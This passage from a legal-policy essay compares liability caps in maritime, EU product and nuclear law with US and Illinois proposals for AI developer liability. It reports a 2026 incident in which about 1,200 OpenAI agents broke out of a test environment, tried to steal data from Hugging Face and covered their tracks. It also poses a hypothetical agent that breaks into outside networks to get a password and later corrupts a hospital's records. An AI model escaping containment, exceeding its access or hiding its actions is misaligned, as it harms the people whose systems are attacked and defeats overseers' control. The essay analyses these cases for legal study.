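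All of these caps are far below what Anthropic could pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, and the highest cap is only about 3% of that. Not all of that money would be available to victims, because the company had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. The 1734 cap was based mainly on the ship's full value. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is probably the full cost of training the model that did the harm, which for Anthropic in 2025 would have been at most $4.1 billion.

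The unit determines how the cap varies between companies, but how much victims receive depends on the rate. A cap based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue would need a rate of 222%, rather than 3%, to cover a $10 billion loss. Parliament could at least debate whether £8 was a fair average value for a ton of ship, whereas a percentage taken from a law on fines has no connection to anything a developer owns or might damage.

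### One flaw in many copies

A cap per event also depends on what counts as one event. The 1894 Act gave a shipowner a separate cap for each "distinct occasion", which usually worked because a ship can be in only one place at a time. A developer can run millions of copies of a model at once, all with the same flaws. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the number of people a "single incident" could kill or injure, but does not define a single incident.

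Suppose ten hospital groups use the same AI model to recommend drug doses. The model misreads a unit of measurement in some patients' records, and 1,000 patients in each group suffer €200,000 of harm each, for a total loss of €2 billion. The developer is liable, but the law caps its liability at €100 million per event.

| What counts as one event | Number of events | Developer pays | Each patient receives |
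|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | 1 | €100 million | €10,000 |
| Each version of the model | 2 | €200 million | €20,000 |
| Each hospital group | 10 | €1 billion | €100,000 |
| Each patient | 10,000 | €2 billion | €200,000 |

The second row assumes that the developer updated the model once without noticing the flaw, and that half of the patients were harmed before the update and half after.

Counting by flaw fits the idea that the developer made one mistake, and it lets an insurer calculate the most it could pay for that mistake. But at €200,000 per patient, the developer reaches its €100 million limit with the first 500 patients and pays nothing more for the other 9,500. If it discovered the flaw after the 500th patient, the prospect of damages would give it no reason to withdraw the model that day instead of the following month. A legislature could reduce this problem by treating harm as a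 new event if it occurs after the developer has learned of the flaw and had time to fix it.

Counting by version could also discourage updates that would make a model safer. Every update would start a new event with a new cap, so a developer could save money by updating its model less often.

If each hospital group counts separately, patients with the same injury can receive different amounts. In a clinic where the model harmed 100 people, the losses would be €20 million, well below the cap, so each patient would recover in full, while patients of the large groups would recover half.

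If each patient counts as an event, the cap has no effect here, because no single patient's loss comes near €100 million. The cap would still protect the developer if one error by one copy blacked out a city. The developer would then owe the full €2 billion for 10,000 separate injuries but at most €100 million for one accident that did the same amount of harm, which is hard to justify.

Lawyers would argue about how to apply whichever rule became law. The misread unit is a simple flaw, but a language model can give thousands of people bad advice, with different errors in each conversation. Its developer could argue that all of these errors came from one training run and should share one cap. Claimants could reply that each conversation went wrong for its own reasons.

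### Europe's ceiling for identical products

European Union law once allowed member states to cap liability per defect. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) made producers strictly liable for defective products, but Article 16 let each member state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by "identical items with the same defect". This single cap applied however many people the defect harmed and wherever they were, and it could not be lower than 70 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro.

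The ceiling was a compromise. According to the directive's preamble, any ceiling was inappropriate under most member states' legal traditions, but some states had different traditions. The ceiling applied only to liability without fault, so it did not limit claims by victims who could prove negligence and sue under ordinary national law.

Germany used the option and set its limit at €85 million, according to the law firm Ashurst. If that limit had applied to the 10,000 hospital patients, each could have recovered at most €8,500, just over 4% of the loss, without proving fault.

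Applying the rule to AI would have raised the question of which systems are identical. Hospitals often adapt a model to their own records and procedures. A developer would want all the adapted versions to count as identical items, so that one ceiling covered them, while patients would want each version to count as a separate product.

European lawmakers have since abolished the option. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It contains no ceiling, and national law may not limit what a producer owes an injured person under it. Another law firm, Luther, points out that Germany's €85 million limit therefore ends.

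The new directive explicitly covers software. According to its preamble, software is a product however a company supplies it, including as an online service, and AI providers count as manufacturers. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service and not a product would therefore not help it against a claim under the directive.

The directive limits liability by the type of loss and claimant instead of the amount. Only individuals can claim, so the hospitals could not recover their own losses. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for work, and pure economic loss alone is not grounds for a claim. But if a defect in the dosing model caused the 10,000 patients' injuries, they could all claim full compensation, limited only by what the developer could pay.

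The preamble also says that a court should be able to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of the same model would presumably qualify, so one patient's proof that the model was defective might help the other 9,999, although each would still have to link the defect to their own injury. Having many copies with the same flaw would then make claims easier to prove, without reducing what each victim could recover.

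No member state can now bring back a cap on these claims on its own. But the directive leaves other kinds of liability to national law, so a state could still cap what a developer owes a business, such as a payment company, for negligence.

The directive exempts free, open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product and sells it, the company, not the original programmers, is liable for the software's defects. A European company that sold a medical chatbot like the one in Tran's example would therefore be liable without any cap. The model's developer would escape liability under the directive only if it had released the weights outside any commercial activity. It is unclear whether a large technology company that gives a model away to attract business would meet that condition.

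## Whose fault would count: AI developers and deployers

European law now treats the company that supplies an AI system as its manufacturer. Maritime law caps shipowners' liability but not shipbuilders'. Anyone applying a condition like "actual fault or privity" to AI therefore first has to decide which company takes the shipowner's place and whose mistakes count as that company's own.

### Owner, captain and builder

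The deployer looks most like a shipowner because it chooses the model and benefits from its work, but the developer fits the role better if the owner is whoever has the most control. A hospital that uses a model to sort incoming patients is like an owner who chooses a crew and earns the freight. But the hospital usually rents access to a model on someone else's computers, so it can't inspect the whole system as an owner can inspect a ship, and the developer can change the model overnight.

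| Role at sea | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Deployer | It often cannot inspect or change the model |
| Manager, who runs the ship for the owner | Company that builds an application on the model | It depends on the developer as much as the deployer does |
| Charterer, who hires the ship and decides where it goes | User who gives an agent a task | It may be a private person with no insurance and no idea how the agent will do the task |
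| Captain and crew | The AI agent | It is not a person, so it cannot be negligent, pay damages or go to prison |
| Shipbuilder | Developer | It often goes on running and changing the model after selling access to it |

The law is also unsettled on users. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unclear whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do.

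The captain is the hardest maritime role to match in AI, because there may be no comparable person when an AI agent does harm. Both maritime fault tests separate the owner's fault from the fault of the people on board, and the *Solong*'s owners kept their liability cap because the proven fault was their captain's. A claimant who proves negligence in an AI case will usually have shown that a person designed, tested or supervised the agent badly. That person probably works for the developer or the deployer, so a company's engineers may resemble a crew more than its model does.

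The law professor Paul Ohm has suggested viewing AI agents as if they were employees. His example was an attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that about 1,200 agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Ohm told a Senate hearing that reports on the incident would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

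If the law adopted Ohm's substitution together with a maritime cap, both victims and developers would benefit. Victims could hold a developer liable for what its agents did, as they can hold a shipowner liable for its crew. But the law would treat the agents' conduct as the crew's rather than the developer's own, so the developer would keep its cap however badly the agents behaved.

### The *Dali*'s owners against its builder

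Shipping already has a dispute between maker and operator. In the summer of 2025, the *Dali*'s owner and manager sued HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the ship's South Korean builder, in federal court in Pennsylvania. They allege that the builder designed the electrical switchboard so badly that a wire could work loose. The builder blames how they ran the ship, including their use of the flushing pump.

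Both accounts could be true, since the ship lost power twice. The bridge might still be standing if either the builder or the operators had done better. AI accidents could easily happen the same way. A model might have a dangerous flaw, and a deployer might have switched off the safeguard that would have contained it.

The American Act of 1851 caps the liability of shipowners but not shipbuilders, which can change who pays for an accident. Suppose an accident causes $100 million in losses, and a court finds the operator 60% at fault and the maker 40%. The operator's liability is capped at $20 million, and the maker has no cap. In some places, a victim can collect the whole loss from any party at fault. If the operator paid its $20 million, the maker would then owe the remaining $80 million, twice its share. Under the 1976 Convention, the maker could not recover the extra $40 million from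 the operator, because the operator's cap also covers claims by others who have paid the victims. Where each party owes only its own share, the maker would pay $40 million and the victims would be left with $40 million in uncompensated losses.

Capping only deployers' liability would shift losses to developers or victims, depending on local liability rules. If the law capped only developers' liability, deployers would be exposed in the same way, and many of them are much smaller than the developers.

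### Ships that steer themselves

Autonomous ships raise these questions within maritime law. The 1976 Convention lets a ship's owner, charterer, manager and operator cap their liability. The cap also protects anyone for whose "act, neglect or default" the owner is responsible, and the insurer of anyone it protects.

An employee who steers the ship from a desk on land clearly qualifies for the cap, since the owner is responsible for its employees wherever they work. A separate company that runs a control room for many owners has a less certain claim. It could argue that it is the ship's operator or manager, or that the owner is responsible for its mistakes. Carey wants the law to give such companies the cap, which suggests she thinks the current wording is not enough.

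The maker of the navigation software usually does not qualify for the owner's cap, because an owner is not normally responsible for an independent supplier's faults. Claims for damaged cargo may be an exception. In *The Muncaster Castle* (1961), a fitter at a ship repair yard failed to close some covers tightly, and seawater ruined the cargo. The House of Lords held the shipowner liable even though it had chosen a reputable yard, because an owner cannot hand over to a contractor its duty to make the ship seaworthy. A software company that botched an update might argue that the owner was likewise responsible for its work, so it could share the owner's cap. But the Lords distinguished repairs from faults that a builder left in the ship before the owner took it over, so the argument would be weaker for software that came with the ship.

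A software company could owe far more than a shipowner for the same accident. If an autonomous ship of 8,000 tons does 50 million SDR of damage to a pier, the shipowner owes at most 5.134 million SDR. The pier's owner could claim the remaining 44.9 million or so from the software company if it could prove that the software was defective or the company negligent.

Automation also moves decisions from the ship to the office. Captain Motin decided alone, at sea, not to call his lookout to the bridge. On an autonomous ship, managers would choose the navigation software, approve its updates and decide whether to keep using it after a near miss. More of the possible mistakes would then be the company's own, and under the old test many owners would have lost their cap as a result. Under Article 4 of the Convention it would make less difference, because claimants would still have to prove that a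 manager knew a collision was probable. Governments at the International Maritime Organization agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be on land and in charge of several ships. A captain could therefore still be at fault, though perhaps one with little influence over any single ship.

### A developer whose tests gave a warning

Suppose a law caps an AI developer's liability at $20 million per event. A developer trains an agent to repair faults in companies' computer networks. In 400 trials before release, the agent breaks into a neighbouring simulated network six times to get a password it needs. The test team reports this, and the vice-president in charge of the product orders a fix. The team then runs 100 more trials without a break-in, and the vice-president approves the release. The chief executive reads in a one-line summary that the problem is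 solved.

Eight months later, an agent working for an accounting firm breaks into a hospital's network in exactly this way and corrupts its records. Twelve patients die or are seriously injured, and the claims total $90 million.

Under the old maritime test, the developer would have to prove that it was not at fault, and its second round of tests would not help much. The agent originally failed 1.5% of the trials. If the fix had done nothing, the agent would still have had about a 22% chance (0.985¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 trials in a row. With 300 trials the chance would have been about 1%, and a careful developer would probably have run that many. The vice-president headed the department responsible, like the traffic manager at Guinness. The chief executive's ignorance would be no defence either, because in *The Marion* the failure to pass a warning up to the managing director was the owner's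 fault. The developer would probably lose its cap and owe the full $90 million.

Article 4 would probably leave the cap in place. The hospital and its patients would have to prove that someone at the top of the company knew such a loss would probably result. The chief executive thought the problem was solved, and so did the vice-president, who might not be senior enough to count anyway. Both should have asked for more trials, but that failure is negligence, which doesn't lift the cap, so the developer would owe $20 million.

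| What happened before release | Cap under "actual fault or privity" | Cap under Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for break-ins | Probably lost, if a careful developer would have tested | Kept |
| Tests gave a warning, and managers wrongly believed the fix had worked | Probably lost | Probably kept |
| Tests gave a warning, and the chief executive knew there was no fix | Lost | Possibly lost |
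| The developer fixed the fault, but a deployer's changes brought it back | Possibly kept | Kept |

The last row follows from *The Empire Jamaica*, in which the owner's fault did not count because it had not contributed to the collision.

The word "probably" in Article 4 could have a different effect on software than on ships. A captain with bad habits might cause one collision in thousands of voyages, so a manager who knows about them can honestly think an accident unlikely. A developer may sell the same agent to thousands of customers. If the agent breaks into an outside network once in 10,000 jobs, and customers give it 50,000 jobs a year, the developer should expect five break-ins a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A chief executive who knew the break-in rate and the number of jobs would know that a break-in was close to certain, though very unlikely on any particular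 job.

No court has had to decide whether to count in this way. Baker's judgment in the *Solong* case gives claimants some support because he held that an owner need not have foreseen which vessel its ship would hit. By the same reasoning, a developer need not have foreseen which network its agent would attack. But most break-ins might do little damage, and someone who expects five break-ins does not necessarily expect twelve patients to die or suffer serious injuries.

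Some lawyers think the incidents of 2026 have already limited what developers can claim not to know. Johnson quotes the attorney Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company whose agent hacked an outsider could plead ignorance, and that after a second, third or fourth case "we can't say that anymore". He was discussing criminal law, but his argument would also be strong under the old maritime test, which was based on what a careful manager would have found out. It is weaker under Article 4, because knowing that agents sometimes hack outsiders is different from knowing that a particular agent probably will.

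### Whether the rule would discourage testing

A developer that ran no trials would keep its cap most easily under Article 4, because nobody in the company could have known of the danger. Test results are evidence of knowledge, and in the hospital case they could raise the developer's liability from $20 million to $90 million. A company that expected to find problems it could not fix would therefore have a financial reason not to test.

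This incentive is limited because tests also prevent accidents, customers ask for the results, and engineers need to know what is wrong with a model to improve it. The incentive would probably be strongest for rare and catastrophic failures, where these other benefits are least likely to justify a test.

The old test, "actual fault or privity", instead encourages developers to test. Since the developer has to prove that it took care, test records are its best evidence, and a failure to test counts against it. It loses the cap if it finds a danger and does too little about it, and probably also if it never looked. On this point the old test suits AI better than the wording that replaced it, although insurers would dislike it for the same reasons as in the 1970s.

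A legal duty to test would not by itself fix Article 4. A developer that ignored the duty would break the law but still not know that a loss was probable. Lawmakers would have to make testing a condition of the cap, so that a developer that skipped the tests would lose its protection whatever its managers knew.

Requiring the developer to publish its test reports would also let the hospital know, at least, that the company had seen the danger before release. If the reports were secret, the hospital would face the same obstacle as the tanker's side in the *Solong* case, which could not search the owners' files.

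Incident reports could also help show what a company knew. In October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", Eastland reports. A company that had reported an incident could hardly deny knowing about it later. But a report to officials helps a victim only if the victim can see it. Companies may also word their reports with lawsuits in mind, as some did after data breaches. An outside auditor has less reason to be vague, and its written warning to the board would be strong evidence of what top management knew.

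### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois came closer than most places to giving AI developers a protection that depends on fault. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. Under the text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents about safety. The bill relies on three definitions:

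- A developer is any person or organisation that has trained a frontier model or started to train one.
- A frontier model is one whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations or whose compute costs more than $100 million.
- A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights.

The model must also have caused or "materially enabled" the harm through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. This includes crimes that require only negligence.

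The first document is a safety protocol, which must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would count as dangerous and what precautions it takes. The developer must have followed this protocol before releasing the model. The second is a report on the results of those tests. Developers can redact both documents to protect security and trade secrets. They need not publish new documents for a model if they do not reasonably foresee a material difference between it and a model they have already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety rules for such models, or by letting a federal agency test its models.

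SB 3444 sets no maximum sum, so it is an exemption rather than a cap. The table shows the difference if the agent in the earlier example attacks ten hospitals instead of one, with the same harm at each. It assumes that the developer was negligent but not reckless, and that the ten attacks count as one event.

| Rule | One hospital: 12 patients, $90 million | Ten hospitals: 120 patients, $900 million |
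|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $90 million | $900 million |
| Cap of $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| SB 3444 | $90 million | $0 |

Under SB 3444, a developer would pay less for a catastrophe than for a moderately bad accident. If the number of injuries was close to 100, each side would have to argue the reverse of its usual position: the developer would try to prove that its model had injured at least 100 people, and the victims that it had injured fewer. The bill does not require the 100 injuries to come from a single incident, so a developer might try to reach that number by adding up several accidents.

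The closest maritime parallel to SB 3444 is the 1894 Act's exemption for fire. But that exemption affected only merchants with goods on board, and shipowners lost it if they were themselves negligent. SB 3444 would have protected developers against claims by strangers, unless the developer had caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

The bill's test would still have been easier for victims to meet than Article 4's. American courts generally treat recklessness as the conscious disregard of a substantial risk, even if the risk is not probable. If the chief executive in the example had known about the six break-ins and released the agent without a fix, a court could well have called that reckless. But the bill does not say whose recklessness would count as the company's or which side would have to prove it. Victims who failed to prove recklessness would also have been worse off than under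 the Convention, which would at least have left them a share of a limitation fund.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the fate of the bill

OpenAI testified in favor of Illinois's SB 3444 in the spring. A spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they focus on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026).

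Munis also interviewed Gabriel Weil and Anat Lior, who criticised the low standard of conduct the bill demanded. Lior said that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. American courts may not apply this rule, known as strict liability, to AI. They are more likely to apply ordinary negligence, but the bill would have been a large concession even by that standard, because a developer could have caused a catastrophe through carelessness and owed nothing.

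In May, OpenAI changed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) records that the company's representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for support. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Under SB 3444, publishing a safety protocol was only a condition of the exemption, so very little of the bill would have remained without the exemption.

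Cunningham wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to contain sweeping relief from liability, PPC Land reports. The bill missed a committee deadline on 22 May and went back to the Senate's Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it follows the California and New York laws on frontier models but also requires an independent third-party audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the audits begin in 2028 and that victims cannot sue under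 the Act itself. Illinois therefore requires the kind of disclosure that SB 3444 would have rewarded with an exemption.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from June 2025, would similarly protect developers in exchange for disclosure. It would shield them from civil claims over mistakes an AI system makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and what it is for, and keep that information up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or dishonestly would lose the protection.

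The RISE Act is narrower than SB 3444 because it covers only professional use, but it applies to harm of any size. It leaves the professional's own liability in place, on the theory that a doctor who knows a model's limits can decide when to trust it. This works if the doctor could have spotted the error. If even a careful doctor would have missed it, the doctor is not negligent, the developer is exempt unless it was reckless, and the patient has no one to claim from.

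Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would widen liability instead. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. That would defeat OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. Under one of the bill's tests, ordinary negligence, a developer would be liable if its failure to use reasonable care caused harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill as bad for the economy. In the hospital example, the vice-president's reliance on 100 trials could be enough for liability.

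The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a product liability bill, suggests how to divide responsibility between maker and operator. It would hold a deployer liable as if it were the developer if the deployer substantially changed the system, or caused the harm by deliberately misusing the system contrary to the developer's warranty. If a similar rule applied to the *Dali*, a court would have to decide whether using the flushing pump substantially changed the ship.

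Congress turned its attention to AI agents after the Hugging Face incident. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use that law as it stands.

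Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to amend it, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports. Hawley had announced a test of recklessness for both sides, Roll Call notes, with AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The terms that 葉 gives are stricter for developers. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage. (An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so the wording probably refers to the operator's own recklessness.)

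"Should have known" is close to the old maritime standard. The developer in the hospital example would almost certainly meet that part of the test, because its trials had shown that the agent could hack. The dispute would be about whether its fix was a reasonable safeguard. Ignorance would not help a developer that had run no trials.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

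Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe.

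| Proposal | Conduct that makes a developer liable | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, for critical harms, if it published the documents | Narrower | Back in committee since May 2026 |
| RISE Act | Recklessness or dishonesty, for errors in professional use | Narrower | Introduced June 2025, not law |
| AI LEAD Act | Lack of reasonable care, among other grounds | Wider | Introduced September 2025, not law |
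| Hawley and Murphy's bill on agents | No reasonable safeguards, when it knew or should have known of the hacking ability | Wider | Introduced by 1 October 2026, not law |
| CLAIM Act | Not settled | Wider | Draft of October 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Breach of a duty of care, if victims can sue for it | Unclear | No text published by mid-September 2026 |

None of these proposals caps damages, but the one from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar could still reduce what victims recover because it would override state AI laws. If the final text overrides only state rules written for AI, the hospital could still sue the developer as before. Ordinary negligence and product liability are also mostly state law. If the text overrides those too and gives victims no federal claim in return, the developer could owe them nothing, even for harm from a danger its own tests had found.

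## Caps joined to strict liability and compulsory insurance

Nuclear law largely avoids disputes like the one in the hospital example over whether a company was careful enough. Under strict liability, a reactor's owner must pay for a serious accident even if it took every precaution, and it must have the money ready. In return, the law caps its liability. Some proposals for AI adopt all three rules, while others keep strict liability but drop the cap.

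### The Price-Anderson Act

According to Tran, American companies hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because a single accident could cost more than they and their insurers had. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the law's current terms.

The Act makes the reactor's owner responsible for all damages that courts award to the public, an arrangement called channelling. If a faulty valve causes the accident, the owner pays, not the valve's manufacturer. After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner must waive most of its legal defences, so it cannot escape liability by showing that it took care. The waiver does not cover smaller accidents, although Tran describes the Act as imposing strict liability on operators in general.

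Each owner must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so people who live near a reactor depend on this scheme.

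If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. They owe up to $158.0 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if that is not enough, for a total of $165.9 million. The scheme has 95 reactors, so the most that victims of one accident can receive is:

$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) = about $16.3 billion

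This sum is also the cap on the industry's liability. If victims lose more, Congress has to decide whether to pay them, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

This calculation has no equivalent to a ship's tonnage. The cap depends on how many reactors the country has, so it would fall by about $1.7 billion if ten of them left the scheme, although the others would be no safer. For reactors under 100 megawatts, however, regulators calculate the required insurance from the plant's capacity and the local population density, up to $74 million. Population density is a better indicator of how many people an accident could hurt than a ship's tonnage is.

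### One accident within the cap and one beyond it

| Who pays | $6 billion accident | $40 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer of the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $5.5 billion ($57.9 million per reactor) | $15.8 billion ($165.9 million per reactor) |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $0 | $23.7 billion |

Victims of the $6 billion accident can recover all their losses, but the last of the money arrives in the third year because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. A company with ten reactors pays $579 million in total, even if the accident happened at someone else's plant.

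The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same $57.9 million as every other reactor owner, which is less than 1% of the harm. The owner has other reasons to be careful, since it has probably lost its reactor and may lose its licence. The other owners also have a reason to watch it, because they pay too.

Victims of the $40 billion accident recover about 41% of their losses on average. The payments take more than six years, and a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first.

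### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The scheme's largest payout followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, which the Baltimore dockworkers could not recover under *Robins*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total at about $71 million, including the cost of litigation that lasted until 2003.

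This is good evidence that insurers can pay small claims quickly when the law settles in advance who is responsible. But no American nuclear accident has yet cost the public more than the insurance on one site, so the industry has never had to share a loss and the cap has not been tested. The regulator also decided that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the owner did not have to waive its defences and strict liability has not been tested either.

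At Fukushima in 2011, three Japanese reactors released radiation and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, or about half the damage. That figure is based on three separate releases, each with its own round of industry payments. As in the shipping dispute over distinct occasions, the limit depends on how a court counts events. If it treated the releases as one event because one tsunami caused them all, the limit would be $16.3 billion, or 18% of the damage.

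Japanese law did not cap the operator's liability, but the government still had to provide money. Unlimited strict liability had also failed to ensure good management. Kierans and colleagues cite research that attributes the disaster partly to "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japan's nuclear governance.

Many other countries follow the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both place liability on the nuclear operator alone, without proof of fault, and send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Tran reports that the Paris system provides at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states jointly. The total is about 2% of the damage at Fukushima. The Vienna Convention lets each state choose the amount.

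When governments drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria argued that channelling liability to the operator put efficiency ahead of justice. Under channelling, victims cannot sue a supplier whose carelessness causes a meltdown.

### Trout's "Critical AI Occurrences"

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar exchange for developers of the most advanced AI models. They would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them. Lawmakers might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the use of biological or nuclear weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure.

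The definition includes near misses, so it might cover the agent that broke into one hospital's network, if the same agent could just as easily have broken into a hundred. The twelve patients then wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue the deployer or anyone else. Trout expects this to reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their money on one policyholder.

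Trout's paper uses a cap of $200 billion only as an example. Trout thinks a much higher cap would lead companies to do less AI development rather than take more care, but does not calculate the level at which this would begin. Trout also argues that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without a cap, and that AI's benefits to society justify keeping premiums affordable.

### Does a cap above a company's assets cost victims anything?

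A liability cap normally weakens a company's financial incentive to take care. Trout replies that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay. If the cap is well above that wealth, and the law also requires insurance, victims should recover more than they would from an unlimited claim against an uninsured company.

Victims can recover no more than their loss, the cap, or the company's assets plus its insurance, whichever is smallest. The table applies a $200 billion cap to a $500 billion loss.

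| Company's assets | Insurance | Recovered without a cap | Recovered with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| $190 billion | $20 billion | $210 billion | $200 billion |
| $400 billion | $20 billion | $420 billion | $200 billion |

The argument works for the $10 billion company. It fails narrowly for the $190 billion company, because the cap has to exceed assets and insurance combined, and by a wide margin for the $400 billion one. Some AI developers are already that rich. Trout's own 2025 article puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each.

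Lawmakers who set a cap well above a young company's assets would also have to keep raising it as the company grew. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion in early 2025, less than half of what it had on hand when it filed for its stock market listing in 2026.

Exclusive liability can cost victims money even when the cap has no effect. Suppose an accident costs $30 billion, the developer has $10 billion in assets and $2 billion of insurance, and a much richer cloud provider was partly at fault. Where the law lets victims collect the whole loss from any party at fault, they could recover all $30 billion. If they may sue only the developer, they get $12 billion, unless the developer can recover part of the bill from the cloud provider. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that exclusive liability usually still allows such claims between companies.

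### Where the money would come from

Price-Anderson caps liability at the amount the industry can insure, so there is money to pay claims up to the cap. A $200 billion cap on AI liability would far exceed any available insurance.

In a 2025 article, Trout suggests requiring a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, which is 1% of the earlier paper's cap. Based on conversations with insurers, it seems a few might sell several hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered, compared with about 0.2% for a nuclear site with one reactor. Trout thinks the ordinary market would probably fail for cover above $500 million.

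The article also finds that the richest developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion. Trout called this surprising, since the 2024 proposal rested partly on developers' inability to pay. The article gives more weight to other reasons for carelessness, such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. Insurance might still help with these problems, but they do not support a cap.

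Trout and colleagues, who come from insurers, universities and AI companies and do not all endorse every claim, also favour an insurer owned by the developers. They discuss making the rest of the industry pay when the responsible company cannot. There is some evidence that shared liability makes companies police one another. According to Trout, the nuclear industry's own safety body once got a utility's chief executive fired by sharing unheeded warnings with the utility's board and regulator.

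But AI has far fewer companies to share a loss. Five developers would each owe about $3.2 billion if they split the $15.8 billion that reactor owners can owe in total, and $40 billion if they split $200 billion.

Trout and colleagues want the government to pay for damage above the industry's share, as they say it does for nuclear accidents. For large reactors, however, the law commits Congress only to considering the matter.

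### Weil's punitive damages

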